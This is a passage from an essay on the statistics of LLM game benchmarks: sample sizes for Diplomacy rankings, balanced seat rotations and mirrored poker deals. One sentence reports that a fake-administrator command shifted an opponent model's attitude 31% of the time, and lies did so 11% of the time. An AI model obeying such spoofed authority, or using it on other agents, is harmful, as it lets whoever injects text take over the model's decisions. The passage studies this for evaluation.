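|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full press | 0.65 | 0.79 | 2.44 | −4.1 to 5.4 |
| No press | 3.1 | 0.021 | 1.34 | 0.5 to 5.7 |

The p-value of 0.79 means that if the two models were equal, they would differ by at least this much, in either direction, 79% of the time. If o3's true lead were exactly 0.65, Kimi-K2 would still finish ahead in about 40% of repeats of the full-press tournament.

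The no-press result is reasonable evidence that o3 is the better of the two when nobody can talk, but much weaker evidence that negotiation holds o3 back. The second claim requires o3's lead to be larger without press than with it. The observed increase is 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points, with a standard error of √(2.44² + 1.34²), or 2.8. That increase is not significant (p = 0.38), even though o3's lead is significant without press and not significant with it.

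Judging by the standard errors, full-press results had about 3.3 times the variance of no-press results for these two models, if both versions used 20 games per model. Negotiation seems to add a lot of noise, perhaps because a single message can change an alliance and the rest of the game. A no-press tournament could therefore detect a gap of the same size with less than a third as many games, but it would not test persuasion.

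### How many games a gap needs

The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. (The word has nothing to do with the powers on the board.) Suppose o3's true full-press lead is 0.65 points. The number of games needed follows from the figures above:

1. A p-value of 0.79 corresponds to a difference of 0.266 standard errors. The standard error is therefore 0.65 / 0.266 = 2.44 points with 20 games per model.
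2. To be significant at the 5% level, an observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors.
3. Observed differences scatter around the true one. For 80% of them to clear that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, at 2.80 in total.
4. The standard error therefore has to fall to 0.65 / 2.80 = 0.232 points.
5. That is 10.5 times smaller than 2.44. Because of the square root in the standard error, the tournament needs 10.5² times as many games, or about 2,200 per model.

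The same steps give a general formula, where σ is the standard deviation of a single game and δ is the true difference:

**games per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²**

For these two models, σ is about 7.7 points. Testing o3 cost $250 for 20 games, or $12.50 a game, so the price rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True gap in game score | Games per model | Cost for o3 alone |
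|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 20 | $250 |
| 5 | 38 | $475 |
| 3 | 104 | $1,300 |
| 2 | 234 | $2,900 |
| 1 | 935 | $11,700 |
| 0.65 | 2,200 | $27,500 |

At this level of noise, twenty games are enough to detect a gap of about 7 points. For a gap of 0.65 points, the power is only about 6%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate, and in more than a fifth of the significant results the weaker model would appear better.

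The true gap may not be 0.65. The interval runs from a clear lead for Kimi-K2 to a clear lead for o3, so a sample size calculated from the observed gap is just as uncertain. Organisers do better to decide before they start what smallest difference they would care about, and calculate the number of games from that. Allowing for all 66 comparisons raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.37 and multiplies every figure in the table by about 2.3, so detecting a gap of 0.65 would take about 5,000 games per model.

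Weak models are far cheaper to compare. Mistral-Small-3.2 and gemma-3-12b have standard deviations of about 2.5 and 2.3, so detecting a gap of 0.65 between them would take only about 215 games each. Mistral-Small cost $0.75 a game, so its share would cost roughly $160.

Some tournaments report only how often each model wins outright. For two solo rates, the formula uses the variance *p*(1 − *p*) of each. Suppose one model truly solos in 10% of its games and another in 7%:

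**games per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350**

In a 20-game test, the better of these models would win 2 games on average and the other 1.4. At o3's price, 1,350 games would cost about $17,000.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that their benchmark might separate models better with more trials or a later final year. Longer games would give a strong model more time to turn an advantage into a win, but they also cost more and may be noisier. If a game twice as long costs twice as much, longer games are a better use of the budget than additional ones only if they increase the gap between models by more than 41% relative to the standard deviation.

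### What fixing the seat and the opponents buys

Having every tested model play France probably saves fewer games than the inventors of this design hoped. In human games, the power a player drew accounted for less than 1% of the variance in solo wins. If language models are similar, assigning powers at random would have made the scores only slightly noisier, and about one extra game per hundred would have made up for it. The main benefit of the fixed seat is that no tested model can draw an easier set of powers than another, which matters when each plays only 20 games. Having each model play each of the seven powers three times would have the same benefit and take only 21 games.

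Keeping the opponents the same probably removes more noise than fixing the seat, since the opponents can change a score far more than the seat does. It also keeps the test cheap, because six of the seven players are copies of a small open-weight model.

The tradeoff is that the ranking measures only how well a model plays France, under one set of prompts, against six copies of one weak opponent. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only France, stopped at 1925, limited negotiation and used opponents that may not represent the full range of play. They recommend testing all seven powers and more varied opponents.

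The paper's own case studies suggest that the choice of opponent may matter. As France, Kimi-K2 threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small, got everything it demanded, and then invaded anyway. As Turkey, facing o3 as Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia eliminated it by the autumn of 1905, and Kimi-K2 passed on intelligence about its other neighbours as it left the game. Two games cannot establish a pattern, but a model that bullies weak opponents and gives in to strong ones would do well in a benchmark full of weak opponents and could drop several places in a stronger field.

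*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) later used a strong opponent instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It measured the average number of supply centres that each model held, apparently over ten games with each power. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.70 ± 0.35 against copies of itself, close to the 34 / 7 = 4.86 that equal players would average once every centre has an owner. The other outside models averaged between 2.46 and 3.16, around or below the 3.14 centres that an average power starts with.

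Against strong opponents, most of the models thus scored close together at the bottom of the scale, whereas against Devstral-Small the better ones spread out at the top. According to the paper, its own small agent outperformed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8.8%, averaging 2.96 ± 0.20 centres to Gemini's 2.72 ± 0.26. The difference is 0.24 ± 0.33 centres, so the data do not show which is better.

### Prompts can outweigh the choice of model

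Duffy and colleagues used a simple set of prompts in the 20-game benchmark to see how the models play without coaching. But even the standard prompt was not entirely neutral, since it told models to expand aggressively and avoid passive moves.

The researchers also wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of the prompt. Small models wasted many turns by ordering their units to hold, and holds made up 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders. In the first version, the researchers told the model to support its own attacks before those of its allies, which lowered the share to 45.8%. In the second, they argued that even failed attacks tie down defenders, and the share fell to 40.8%. In the third, they stated that holding never wins and required the model to list the centres it was about to capture, and the share fell to 24.1%.

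This third version took Devstral-Small from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10 and nearly doubled the number of centres the model captured. Ten games per version is a very small sample, but the effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.02. The size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 81 percentage points. Detecting a true difference between 30% and 90% takes only about seven games per version by the formula for solo rates, compared with 1,350 for a difference between 7% and 10%.

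Aggressive prompts can change the ranking of models if they help some more than others, and Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) suggests that they do. According to the article, aggressive prompting turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from a weak player into a serious contender, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong without it. The freely available part of the article gives no win rates or numbers of games, so this is only an informal observation. If it is right, a benchmark with plain prompts and one with tuned prompts would rank the two models differently, and each ranking could be correct for its own conditions.

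### Replaying one phase instead of a whole game

Comparing many prompts over full games would be expensive, so Duffy and colleagues developed Critical State Analysis. It replays a single phase from a saved game position 30 to 120 times, changing one thing between sets of replays. Each replay uses about 1/80 of the tokens of a full game to 1930, so 120 replays use about as many as one and a half games. The researchers put the cost of such an experiment below $10.

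In one experiment, Devstral-Small played all seven powers while the researchers varied its prompts and counted successful orders. Three changes helped: adding a short list of possible moves, explaining support orders with twelve examples, and leaving out the record of earlier orders. The explanation of support orders mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support orders, a difference that would have been hard to notice from final scores.

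Another experiment started from a position in the spring of 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey was told to win the others over by one of six methods, with 20 replays per method. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lies changed Mistral-Small's attitude 11% of the time, and a command from a fake administrator changed it 31% of the time.

The method saves so much partly because it measures things like the rate of successful orders or a neighbour's friendliness instead of wins. Improving these should help a player win, but a prompt that improves one phase might do harm over twenty years of play. The method therefore works best for choosing which prompts to test in full games.

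Repeated replays also share a position, which limits how far their results generalise. Suppose the true effect of a new prompt varies between positions with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the noise in a single replay has a standard deviation of 20. With *k* positions and *m* replays of each, the standard error of the average effect is

**√(4² / *k* + 20² / (*k* × *m*))**

Replaying one position 120 times gives a standard error of 4.4 points, while replaying twelve positions ten times each gives 2.2. More replays of the single position could never bring the error below 4 points, because every replay shares that position's peculiarities, much as every game played as France shares the peculiarities of France.

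## Rotating seven models through seven powers

The alternative to testing every model as France is to put several models at one table and exchange their powers between games. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Diplomacy against one another, but kept each side's set of powers the same between games.

### Powers that never changed hands

SPIN-Bench tests planning and social reasoning. In its main Diplomacy experiments, two to five players share the seven powers. The tested model gets one block of powers and a fixed set of opponents gets the rest. With two players, GPT-4o held Austria, England, France and Germany, and the tested model held Italy, Russia and Turkey. Yao and colleagues ran each arrangement once without negotiation and once with it. The last three columns give the tested model's final centre count in those two games, in that order.

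| Players | Tested model's powers | Centres at the start | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27, 15 | 22, 18 | 16, 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20, 10 | 15, 18 | 6, 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17, 10 | 15, 17 | 7, 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15, 4 | 1, 6 | 0, 1 |

Yao and colleagues list one assignment of powers for each number of players and describe no games with the blocks of powers swapped, although they did switch sides halfway through their two-player board games. The tested models within a row had the same powers, so readers can compare them with each other, but comparing a tested model with its opponent is much harder.

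Take o1's first game. If every centre had an owner at the end, o1 beat GPT-4o by 27 to 7:

**lead of 20 = difference between the models + difference between the blocks + luck**

One game cannot separate these three terms. A second game with the blocks exchanged would have reversed the sign of the middle term, and averaging the two leads would have cancelled it.

The results contain a rough substitute, because GPT-4o was also a tested model and so played against itself. On the same assumption, its three-power block beat its four-power block by 22 to 12. Both sides were the same model, so the lead of 10 came entirely from the blocks and luck. Half of o1's lead may therefore have come from them too. With negotiation, GPT-4o's three-power block won by only 18 to 16, and o1 lost by 15 to 19. All of these figures come from single games.

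Yao and colleagues also report that models gained hardly any centres as the number of players grew, but the fixed blocks meant that the tested model started with fewer centres each time. Without negotiation, o1's gains declined only mildly across the four settings, from 17 centres to 13, 13 and 12. GPT-4o's collapse came with five players, when the tested model moved from Russia to Germany and o1-preview, a strong model, began playing neighbouring France. The number of players, the power and the neighbours all changed at once, so any of them could be responsible. The tested model never played Austria, England or France.

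The same problem affects measurements of negotiating style. Yao and colleagues had six models play the seven powers, so one model must have played two. Other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals and 37% of GPT-4o's. A power in the middle of the map needs different favours from its neighbours than one in a corner, so without rotating the models through the powers, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to o1 rather than the power it played.

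### Dealing the powers at random

Diplomacy's 1976 rulebook avoids fixed seats by having players draw lots for the powers, which it calls the game's only element of chance. Tarzan quotes the rule in *Assigning Powers*, an article for Diplomacy players.

Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a continuing online league, does the same by computer. Each entrant submits a prompt, and Anthropic's Claude plays all seven powers, each with a different entrant's prompt, so the league ranks prompts rather than models. The seed of each game determines which entrant gets which power. Softmax requires its games to draw all their randomness from such a seed, so the assignment of powers can be reproduced. Its guide to competitions defines a round as a frozen batch of games with particular entrants in the seats, but gives no rule for rotating entrants between seats.

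Assigning powers at random favours no model in advance, but the assignments can be uneven in a short series. The chance that a model plays all seven powers in seven random games is 7! / 7⁷, or 0.6%. On average it plays only 4.6 different powers. One recent Cogplomacy round consisted of a single game, and the leader had held first place for 13 rounds. If those rounds also had one game each, there was a 70% chance that the leader had not played every power in those 13 games.

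The seat values that Bakhtin and colleagues fitted to their human tournament show how much harm this does. Among equally strong players, the expected scores of the seven powers have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, while a single game's score has one of about 28. Because the scores in a game add up to 100%, the variance of the difference between two players is 7/3 times the variance of one score, instead of twice. For two equally good models at the same table, the typical gap is then:

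| Random games | Gap due to unequal powers | Gap due to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7 points | 16 points |
| 42 | 0.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 210 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

The uneven assignment of powers accounts for about 1% of the variance. The ordinary standard error already includes this effect, because it is part of the variation between games. Random seating is therefore a reasonable choice.

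Planned seating is still slightly better and needs no extra games. It helps most when organisers want results for each power. Seven models and seven powers make 49 combinations, and in 42 games with random seating each combination comes up six times on average. But two or three of them will typically come up no more than twice, which is too few games to say much about how those models play those powers.

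### Seven games

The shortest balanced schedule is a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Here the rows are games, the columns are models and the symbols are powers, so each model plays each power once in seven games.

The simplest rotation moves each model to the next power after every game. We number the models 0 to 6 and the powers in alphabetical order: Austria 0, England 1, France 2, Germany 3, Italy 4, Russia 5 and Turkey 6. In game *b*, model *x* plays power *x* + *b* modulo 7 (mod 7), which means the count returns to 0 after 6.

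*BayesBench* (2026) uses the same rotation for multiple-choice questions, because language models tend to favour certain answer positions. It proves that the rotation cancels this bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of the answer placed there. The seat effects of the seven powers cancel for the same reason.

Unlike answers on a list, players in Diplomacy affect one another. In the cyclic schedule, model 1 always sits one place after model 0, so the two play as Austria and England, England and France, France and Germany, and so on to Turkey and Austria. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ways to give two models different powers, but this pair uses only seven of them, however often the organisers repeat the schedule.

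This matters because some powers threaten each other more than others do. Austria and Italy, for example, have adjacent home centres at Trieste and Venice. Whenever model 0 plays Italy in the cyclic schedule, model 3 plays Austria. If model 3 is the weakest model, model 0 has an easy target in Austria every time it plays Italy, while the other models face a stronger Austria when they play Italy. A less regular Latin square would vary the distances between models, but seven games can cover at most seven of the 42 possible power assignments for any pair.

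### Forty-two games

The solution is to vary the step as well as the starting point:

**power = *ax* + *b* (mod 7), for *a* = 1 to 6 and *b* = 0 to 6**

This gives 6 × 7 = 42 games. With *a* = 1 it produces the cyclic schedule, with *a* = 2 neighbouring models sit two powers apart, and so on. Five of the games look like this:

| *a*, *b* | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
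|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
| 1, 1 | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey | Austria |
| 2, 0 | Austria | France | Italy | Turkey | England | Germany | Russia |
| 3, 5 | Russia | England | Italy | Austria | Germany | Turkey | France |
| 6, 4 | Italy | Germany | France | England | Austria | Turkey | Russia |

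Over the full schedule, every ordered pair of models occupies every ordered pair of powers exactly once. The proof takes four steps:

1. Every game is a legal seating. If models *x* and *y* had the same power, *a*(*x* − *y*) would be a multiple of 7. Since 7 is prime and *a* is not a multiple of it, *x* and *y* would have to be the same model.
2. Now pick any two different models *x* and *y*, and any two different powers *p* and *q*. A game that seats *x* at *p* and *y* at *q* must satisfy *ax* + *b* = *p* and *ay* + *b* = *q*.
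3. Subtracting gives *a*(*x* − *y*) = *p* − *q*. Modulo a prime, it is possible to divide by any number except 0, so exactly one value of *a* works. It is not 0, because *p* and *q* differ.
4. The first equation then fixes *b* = *p* − *ax*. Exactly one of the 42 games fits.

Suppose model 2 should play France (2) and model 5 Turkey (6). Step 3 gives −3*a* = −4, or 3*a* = 4, so *a* = 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Then *b* = 2 − 12 = −10, which is 4 mod 7. These values give the last game in the table.

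Each model plays each power six times. In the six games in which model 0 plays France, every other model plays each of the remaining six powers once. This balance requires at least 42 games, because any two models can be assigned powers in 42 ways and each game covers only one of them.

Mathematicians have studied such schedules under several names. *Large Sets with Multiplicity* (2020) defines an ordered design as a table in which every row has distinct entries and any *k* columns together contain every ordered selection of *k* symbols equally often. The 42-game schedule is the case with seven symbols, seven columns and *k* = 2. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests for bias in how language models allocate resources, uses a related method with five positions. It rotates the claimants' names, scenarios and request framings by different step sizes, which balances all three against position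 and each other.

Organisers with half the budget can limit the schedule to the 21 games with *a* = 1, 2 and 4. Any two models then meet once on each pair of powers, but never play a second game with those powers swapped. For instance, models 0 and 1 would meet once as France and Germany, with model 0 as France.

It also makes sense to play all seven games with one value of *a* before moving to the next value. Each group of seven is a complete Latin square, so if the money runs out after 28 games, every model will still have played every power four times.

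### What 42 games leave open

The schedule balances pairs of models, but alliances of two against one often decide Diplomacy games. Three models can occupy three powers in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways, and 42 games cover only a fifth of them, with gaps that follow a pattern. For example, England, France and Germany form a triangle of neighbours in the west of the map. Models 0, 1 and 2 hold these three powers in only two games, and model 1 plays France both times. If models 0 and 2 tend to gang up on whoever is between them, the schedule puts model 1 at a disadvantage.

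A perfect schedule for triples would need at least 210 games, but none with exactly 210 exists. Model 0 would play Austria in 30 of the 210 games, and in those 30 the other six models would have to be perfectly balanced in pairs over the other six powers. *On the non-existence of sharply transitive sets of permutations* (2010) notes that such pairwise-balanced schedules correspond to geometric structures called affine planes. An affine plane of order six would require five Latin squares that fit together in a particular way, and Gaston Tarry showed around 1900 that not even two squares of that size fit together this way. For the same reason, six models in a six-seat game have no equivalent of the 42-game schedule.

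Adding an eighth model and having one sit out each game makes perfect balance possible. A schedule of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 games then puts every three models in every three powers exactly once in each order. This balance relies on a rare kind of symmetry that exists for eight objects but not for seven. *Permutation Designs and Sequencing Highly Transitive Group Actions* (2021) uses such symmetries to build balanced tables and describes their scarcity as an unavoidable drawback of the method.

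Playing all 7! = 5,040 seatings of seven models is the only schedule that treats every model in exactly the same way, whatever alliances they form. Duffy and colleagues paid $12.50 a game for o3. If each of the seven models cost that much, 42 games would cost about $3,700 and 5,040 games would cost $441,000.

A much less demanding remedy is to number the models and powers at random before the first game, and again before each repetition of the 42 games. The schedule still favours some trios, but which trios it favours is random, and the advantages average out over repetitions.

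Balance also doesn't remove interactions between models and powers. A model that plays France very well and Italy very badly can have the same average as one that is mediocre with every power. In a full 42-game schedule, each model plays each power six times. With a standard deviation of 28 points per game, a model's average with one power has a standard error of 11 points, and the difference between its averages with two powers has a standard error of 16 points. The schedule therefore reveals only very large interactions.

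### More models than powers

With more than seven models, somebody has to sit out. A balanced incomplete block design arranges this so that every model plays equally often and every pair meets equally often. Two counts have to agree. Each game has seven seats, and each model meets six others whenever it plays:

**7 × games = models × games per model**

**6 × games per model = (models − 1) × meetings per pair**

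Fifteen models fit especially well. With 15 games, each model plays seven times and each pair meets 7 × 6 / 14 = 3 times. One schedule numbers the models and games 0 to 14. In game *g*, the seven powers from Austria to Turkey go to models *g*, *g* + 1, *g* + 2, *g* + 4, *g* + 5, *g* + 8 and *g* + 10, and the count starts again from 0 after 14. These are the three games in which models 0 and 1 meet:

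| Game | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

It works because every difference from 1 to 14 occurs exactly three times among the numbers 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, counting around the circle. For example, a difference of 1 occurs between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 4 and 5. Since each column runs through all 15 models, every model plays every power once. A design with both properties is called a Youden square, after the chemist and statistician William Youden, who developed it in the 1930s for experiments on a tobacco virus. Despite its name, it is a rectangle, here with 15 rows and seven columns.

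Other numbers of entrants can be far more expensive:

| Models | Fewest games for equal meetings | Games per model | Meetings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| 15 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 18 | at least 306 | 119 | 42 |

Every's AI Diplomacy had 18 models, so perfect balance would have taken at least 306 games. With three fewer models, 15 games would have been enough for one balanced cycle. Organisers who can't choose their number of entrants can have each pair meet a nearly equal number of times and use a rating method that adjusts for opponents.

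A cycle of 15 games is balanced but very short. Models 0 and 1 meet in just three of their 42 possible arrangements, and model 0 always plays the power listed earlier. Covering all the arrangements for every pair would take at least 15 × 14 = 210 games. Here too, redrawing the models' numbers before each new cycle helps.

A league that continually accepts new models can't replay all its games for each one. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which grew out of a competition with four text-based games, proposes testing each new model against a frozen set of reference agents. For Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, the set has four agents, so one of them appears twice in each game. Each of the four takes a turn as the duplicate with the new model in each of the six seats, and every such combination is played four times. This makes 96 games, 16 with the new model in each seat.

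A shuffle assigns the secret roles, so the new model may not get each role in its exact proportion. But *MINDGAMES* fixes the seed of every game in advance, so every new model gets the same sequence of roles. An uneven mix of roles may make all their scores a little too high or too low, but it doesn't favour one new model over another.

### How human tournaments seat people

People can't play 42 games in a weekend, so human tournaments are only partly balanced. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) describes a world championship with three qualifying rounds, in which players should not get the same power twice, followed by a final round. With a purely random draw, 39% of players would get a repeat in the qualifying rounds. Drawing three of the seven powers without repetition also cuts the variance that the powers add to a player's three-round average by a third. Most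 players still never play at least three of the powers.

The rules also include a fully balanced event. Players who miss the championship pool can form teams of seven, with one player for each country, and a team's score is the sum of its players' scores. Every team therefore gets each country's advantage or disadvantage once. Teams choose who plays each country, so a specialist in Turkey can play Turkey. A language model tournament could copy this by letting developers enter a different model or prompt for each power, but it would then rank developers' line-ups rather than models.

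Other events let players choose their powers instead of balancing the assignments. Tarzan observes that many Diplomacy circles routinely ignore the rule about drawing lots. *ARMADA Diplomacy Tournament Manager (DTM)*, a program for running tournaments, can either give players a wide geographical variety of powers or let them choose. Diplomacy World, a magazine for players, describes a top board with seeded players and powers selected before the game. If the strongest players choose first, they also get the powers they consider best, which confounds skill with seat. That may be a fair reward in a show match, but it makes the results useless for measuring either.

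### Lost games

A schedule is balanced only if its games finish. *MINDGAMES* discards games that time out and does not log them. Discarding one game at random from a 42-game Diplomacy schedule would hardly matter. If one of a model's six games as France were discarded, its average seat advantage would fall by about 0.13 points.

Missing games distort a model's average far more if they have something in common. Suppose a slow model averages 14.3% over 42 games, or 600 points in total, including two solos. It is most likely to time out when it has many units, which is when it is winning. If timeouts remove the two solos, its average falls to 400 / 40 = 10%. Replaying the missing games with the same seats would restore the balance of powers but might not remove this bias, because the replays that finish would tend to be those in which the model had few units.

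Making every game finish is safer. The harness of Duffy and colleagues orders units to hold when a model fails to answer, so slowness hurts a model's position on the board. In Cogplomacy, scripted players take over all the seats when no language model is available. This keeps the league running, but a fully scripted game provides no information about the entrants' prompts and shouldn't affect their ratings.

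Human tournaments need the most flexible rules. Under NADF rules, the director may replace a player who leaves or let the position stand without orders, and decides how to score it. If the number of players is not a multiple of seven, some may have to sit out or play on two boards at once. For those who play on two boards, only the better score counts, which gives them an advantage because the better of two noisy results is higher on average than a single one.

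When gaps do appear, software can repair the schedule during the tournament. Tabbycat's *Draw Generation (BP)* describes how a program for debating tournaments balances the four speaking positions. Before each round, it calculates a penalty for putting each team in each position and finds the assignment with the lowest total. By default, it penalises large imbalances especially heavily. A Diplomacy organiser could define the penalty as the number of times a model has already played a power. With seven models, a computer can check all 5,040 seatings and choose at random among those with the lowest total.

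### Opponents who recognise each other

In a 42-game schedule with seven models, every pair meets 42 times. If the models keep notes between games, they can reward old allies and punish old traitors, so the games are no longer independent. Human players normally let earlier games influence later ones too. Before the top board in Diplomacy World, one player was considered the biggest threat because they had already soloed as Italy in an earlier round.

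Softmax tries to prevent recognition by having players address one another only by the names of their powers. A model could still give itself away by its writing style, and two entrants could agree on a code phrase. The same person entered the top two prompts in the league's published standings. Nothing suggests that the two prompts cooperated, but hiding names could not have stopped them from doing so. The world championship keeps teammates on separate boards, which is impossible in a league with exactly seven entrants.

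Rotation does not remove the advantage that two of the seven players gain by helping each other in every game. They keep that advantage whichever powers they play, so the results will make it look like skill even if the schedule is perfectly balanced.

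## Playing the same cards twice in LLM poker

In Diplomacy, organisers can balance the powers. Poker adds the luck of the cards, which affects results much more than seat position does, but a computer can deal the same cards again.

Most poker tests for language models use heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. The dealer gives each player two private cards and then lays out up to five shared cards in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold, match the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to their whole stack. Every hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and a player's seat is the blind they post. The small blind bets first in the opening round and last in all later ones, which is an advantage because that player sees what the opponent does before acting. Researchers report results in big blinds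 won per 100 hands, and a strong professional wins about 5.

### 900,000 hands between ten models

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large tournament of this kind that Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, ran with ten models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 100 different episodes of 100 hands, each of them twice, making 20,000 hands per pair. The organisers shuffled the decks for each episode in advance, and the models swapped seats and cards the second time. Each model played 180,000 hands in total. Both stacks returned to 100 big blinds after every hand.

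The last column below converts each interval into the standard deviation of one 100-hand episode, using the 1,800 episodes that each model played.

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation of one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 | 150 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 | 170 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 | 260 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 | 130 |
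| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 to 12 | 130 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 | 170 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 | 90 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 | 180 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 | 170 |

Even after 900,000 hands, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in this table remain unresolved. o3 leads Grok 4 by 3 ± 15, so either could be second, and Grok 4 is not clearly ahead of the two Claude models either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is indistinguishable from both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although Opus is significantly ahead of Flash. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast could finish in any order. (These margins are about 5% wider than the usual formula gives, because two models' averages include the match between them, which counts in opposite directions.)

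GPT-5.2's lead over o3, 17 ± 11, is significant on its own but narrowly misses significance after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs. GPT-5.2 also won most of its matches against each of its nine opponents, which supports its first place. GPT-5 mini is clearly last.

If o3's true lead over Grok 4 is the observed 2.6, shrinking the margin of error to that size would take about 35 times as many hands, or more than six million per model. Smaller tournaments cannot separate such models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention PokerBattle, an earlier contest with about 3,800 hands per model. At a standard deviation of 150 per 100 hands, its margin of error would be about ±48, wide enough to obscure most of the differences in the table.

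A model's playing style also affects how many hands it takes to measure its average result. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 6% of the time. Grok 4's episodes were about three times as noisy, so measuring its average with the same precision takes about nine times as many hands.

Chips won and matches won can also give different impressions of a model's strength. GPT-5 mini finished 80 points behind Gemini 3 Pro but won 65% of the matches between them. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and made much of its profit from huge wins over weak ones.

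### Why mirroring helps

Suppose seat 1 is dealt two aces and seat 2 two kings. In the first playing, model A has the aces and wins 60 big blinds. The models then swap seats and play the same cards again, and model B wins 45 with the aces. A's results, +60 and −45, are mostly luck, but their sum, +15, measures how much better A did than B with the same cards.

In general, let X be A's winnings from seat 1 and Y be B's winnings from the same seat with the same cards. One player's gain is the other's loss, so A's total over both playings is X − Y. Its variance follows in three steps:

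1. Let x and y be the amounts by which X and Y differ from their own averages.
2. The squared deviation of the total is (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy.
3. The averages of x² and y² are the variances of X and Y, and the average of xy is their covariance.

**Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)**

When two models play the same cards, their results have positive covariance because good cards help whoever holds them. The variance of the difference between their results is therefore lower, by twice the covariance, than with two unrelated deals, where the covariance is zero.

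Take 100-hand episodes with a standard deviation of 150 big blinds, so each has a variance of 22,500. Two unrelated episodes have a combined variance of 45,000. If the mirrored results have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 0.6 × 22,500 = 13,500, and the variance of the total is 45,000 − 27,000 = 18,000. Mirroring has removed 60% of the variance, and the same precision takes only 40% as many hands. For a match of 100 mirrored pairs, the effect depends on the correlation as follows:

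| Correlation | 95% margin in big blinds per 100 hands | Unmirrored hands needed to match 20,000 mirrored ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±20.8 | 20,000 |
| 0.3 | ±17.4 | 28,600 |
| 0.6 | ±13.1 | 50,000 |
| 0.9 | ±6.6 | 200,000 |

Mirroring also cancels the seat effect, since both models play both seats.

### How the two playings drift apart

The correlation can be high only while the two playings are similar. If A raises with a weak hand that B would fold, one playing continues and the other ends, and any remaining shared cards affect only the one that continues. Both playings start the next hand with identical cards and full stacks, but by then the models may have learned different things about each other.

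Game Arena encourages this kind of learning. At every decision, a model is given the full text of all earlier hands in the episode, and the harness reveals both players' private cards after each hand. A bluff made in only one of the two playings can therefore change decisions dozens of hands later.

Suppose the correlation between matching hands falls steadily from 0.6 at the start of an episode to 0.2 at the end. If each hand has the same variance and different hands have independent cards, the correlation for the whole episode is about 0.4. Mirroring then removes 40% of the variance, instead of the 60% it would remove if the correlation stayed at 0.6. Shorter episodes would preserve more of the benefit but give models less time to adapt, and adaptation is part of what the organisers wanted to measure.

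The published intervals show no obvious benefit from mirroring. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand, or 130 per 100 hands, in simulated unmirrored poker with the same stacks. The standard deviations implied by Game Arena's intervals average about 160 per 100 hands. Language models may play wilder poker, since GPT-5.2 chose to put money in the pot in 96% of its hands. Another possible reason is the bootstrap, in which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues redrew whole episodes. If they drew the two halves of a mirrored pair separately, their intervals ignore the covariance between the halves and are wider than necessary. Redrawing each pair together might then settle some of the unresolved ranks without any new hands.

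### Subtracting the luck

Burch and colleagues' own method needs no second playing. AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how lucky a player was and subtracts that from the result. It works as follows:

1. Before the evaluation, choose a value function, a rule that estimates how much a player can expect to win from any situation.
2. Whenever the dealer reveals a card, average the estimates over all the cards that could have come, weighted by their probabilities.
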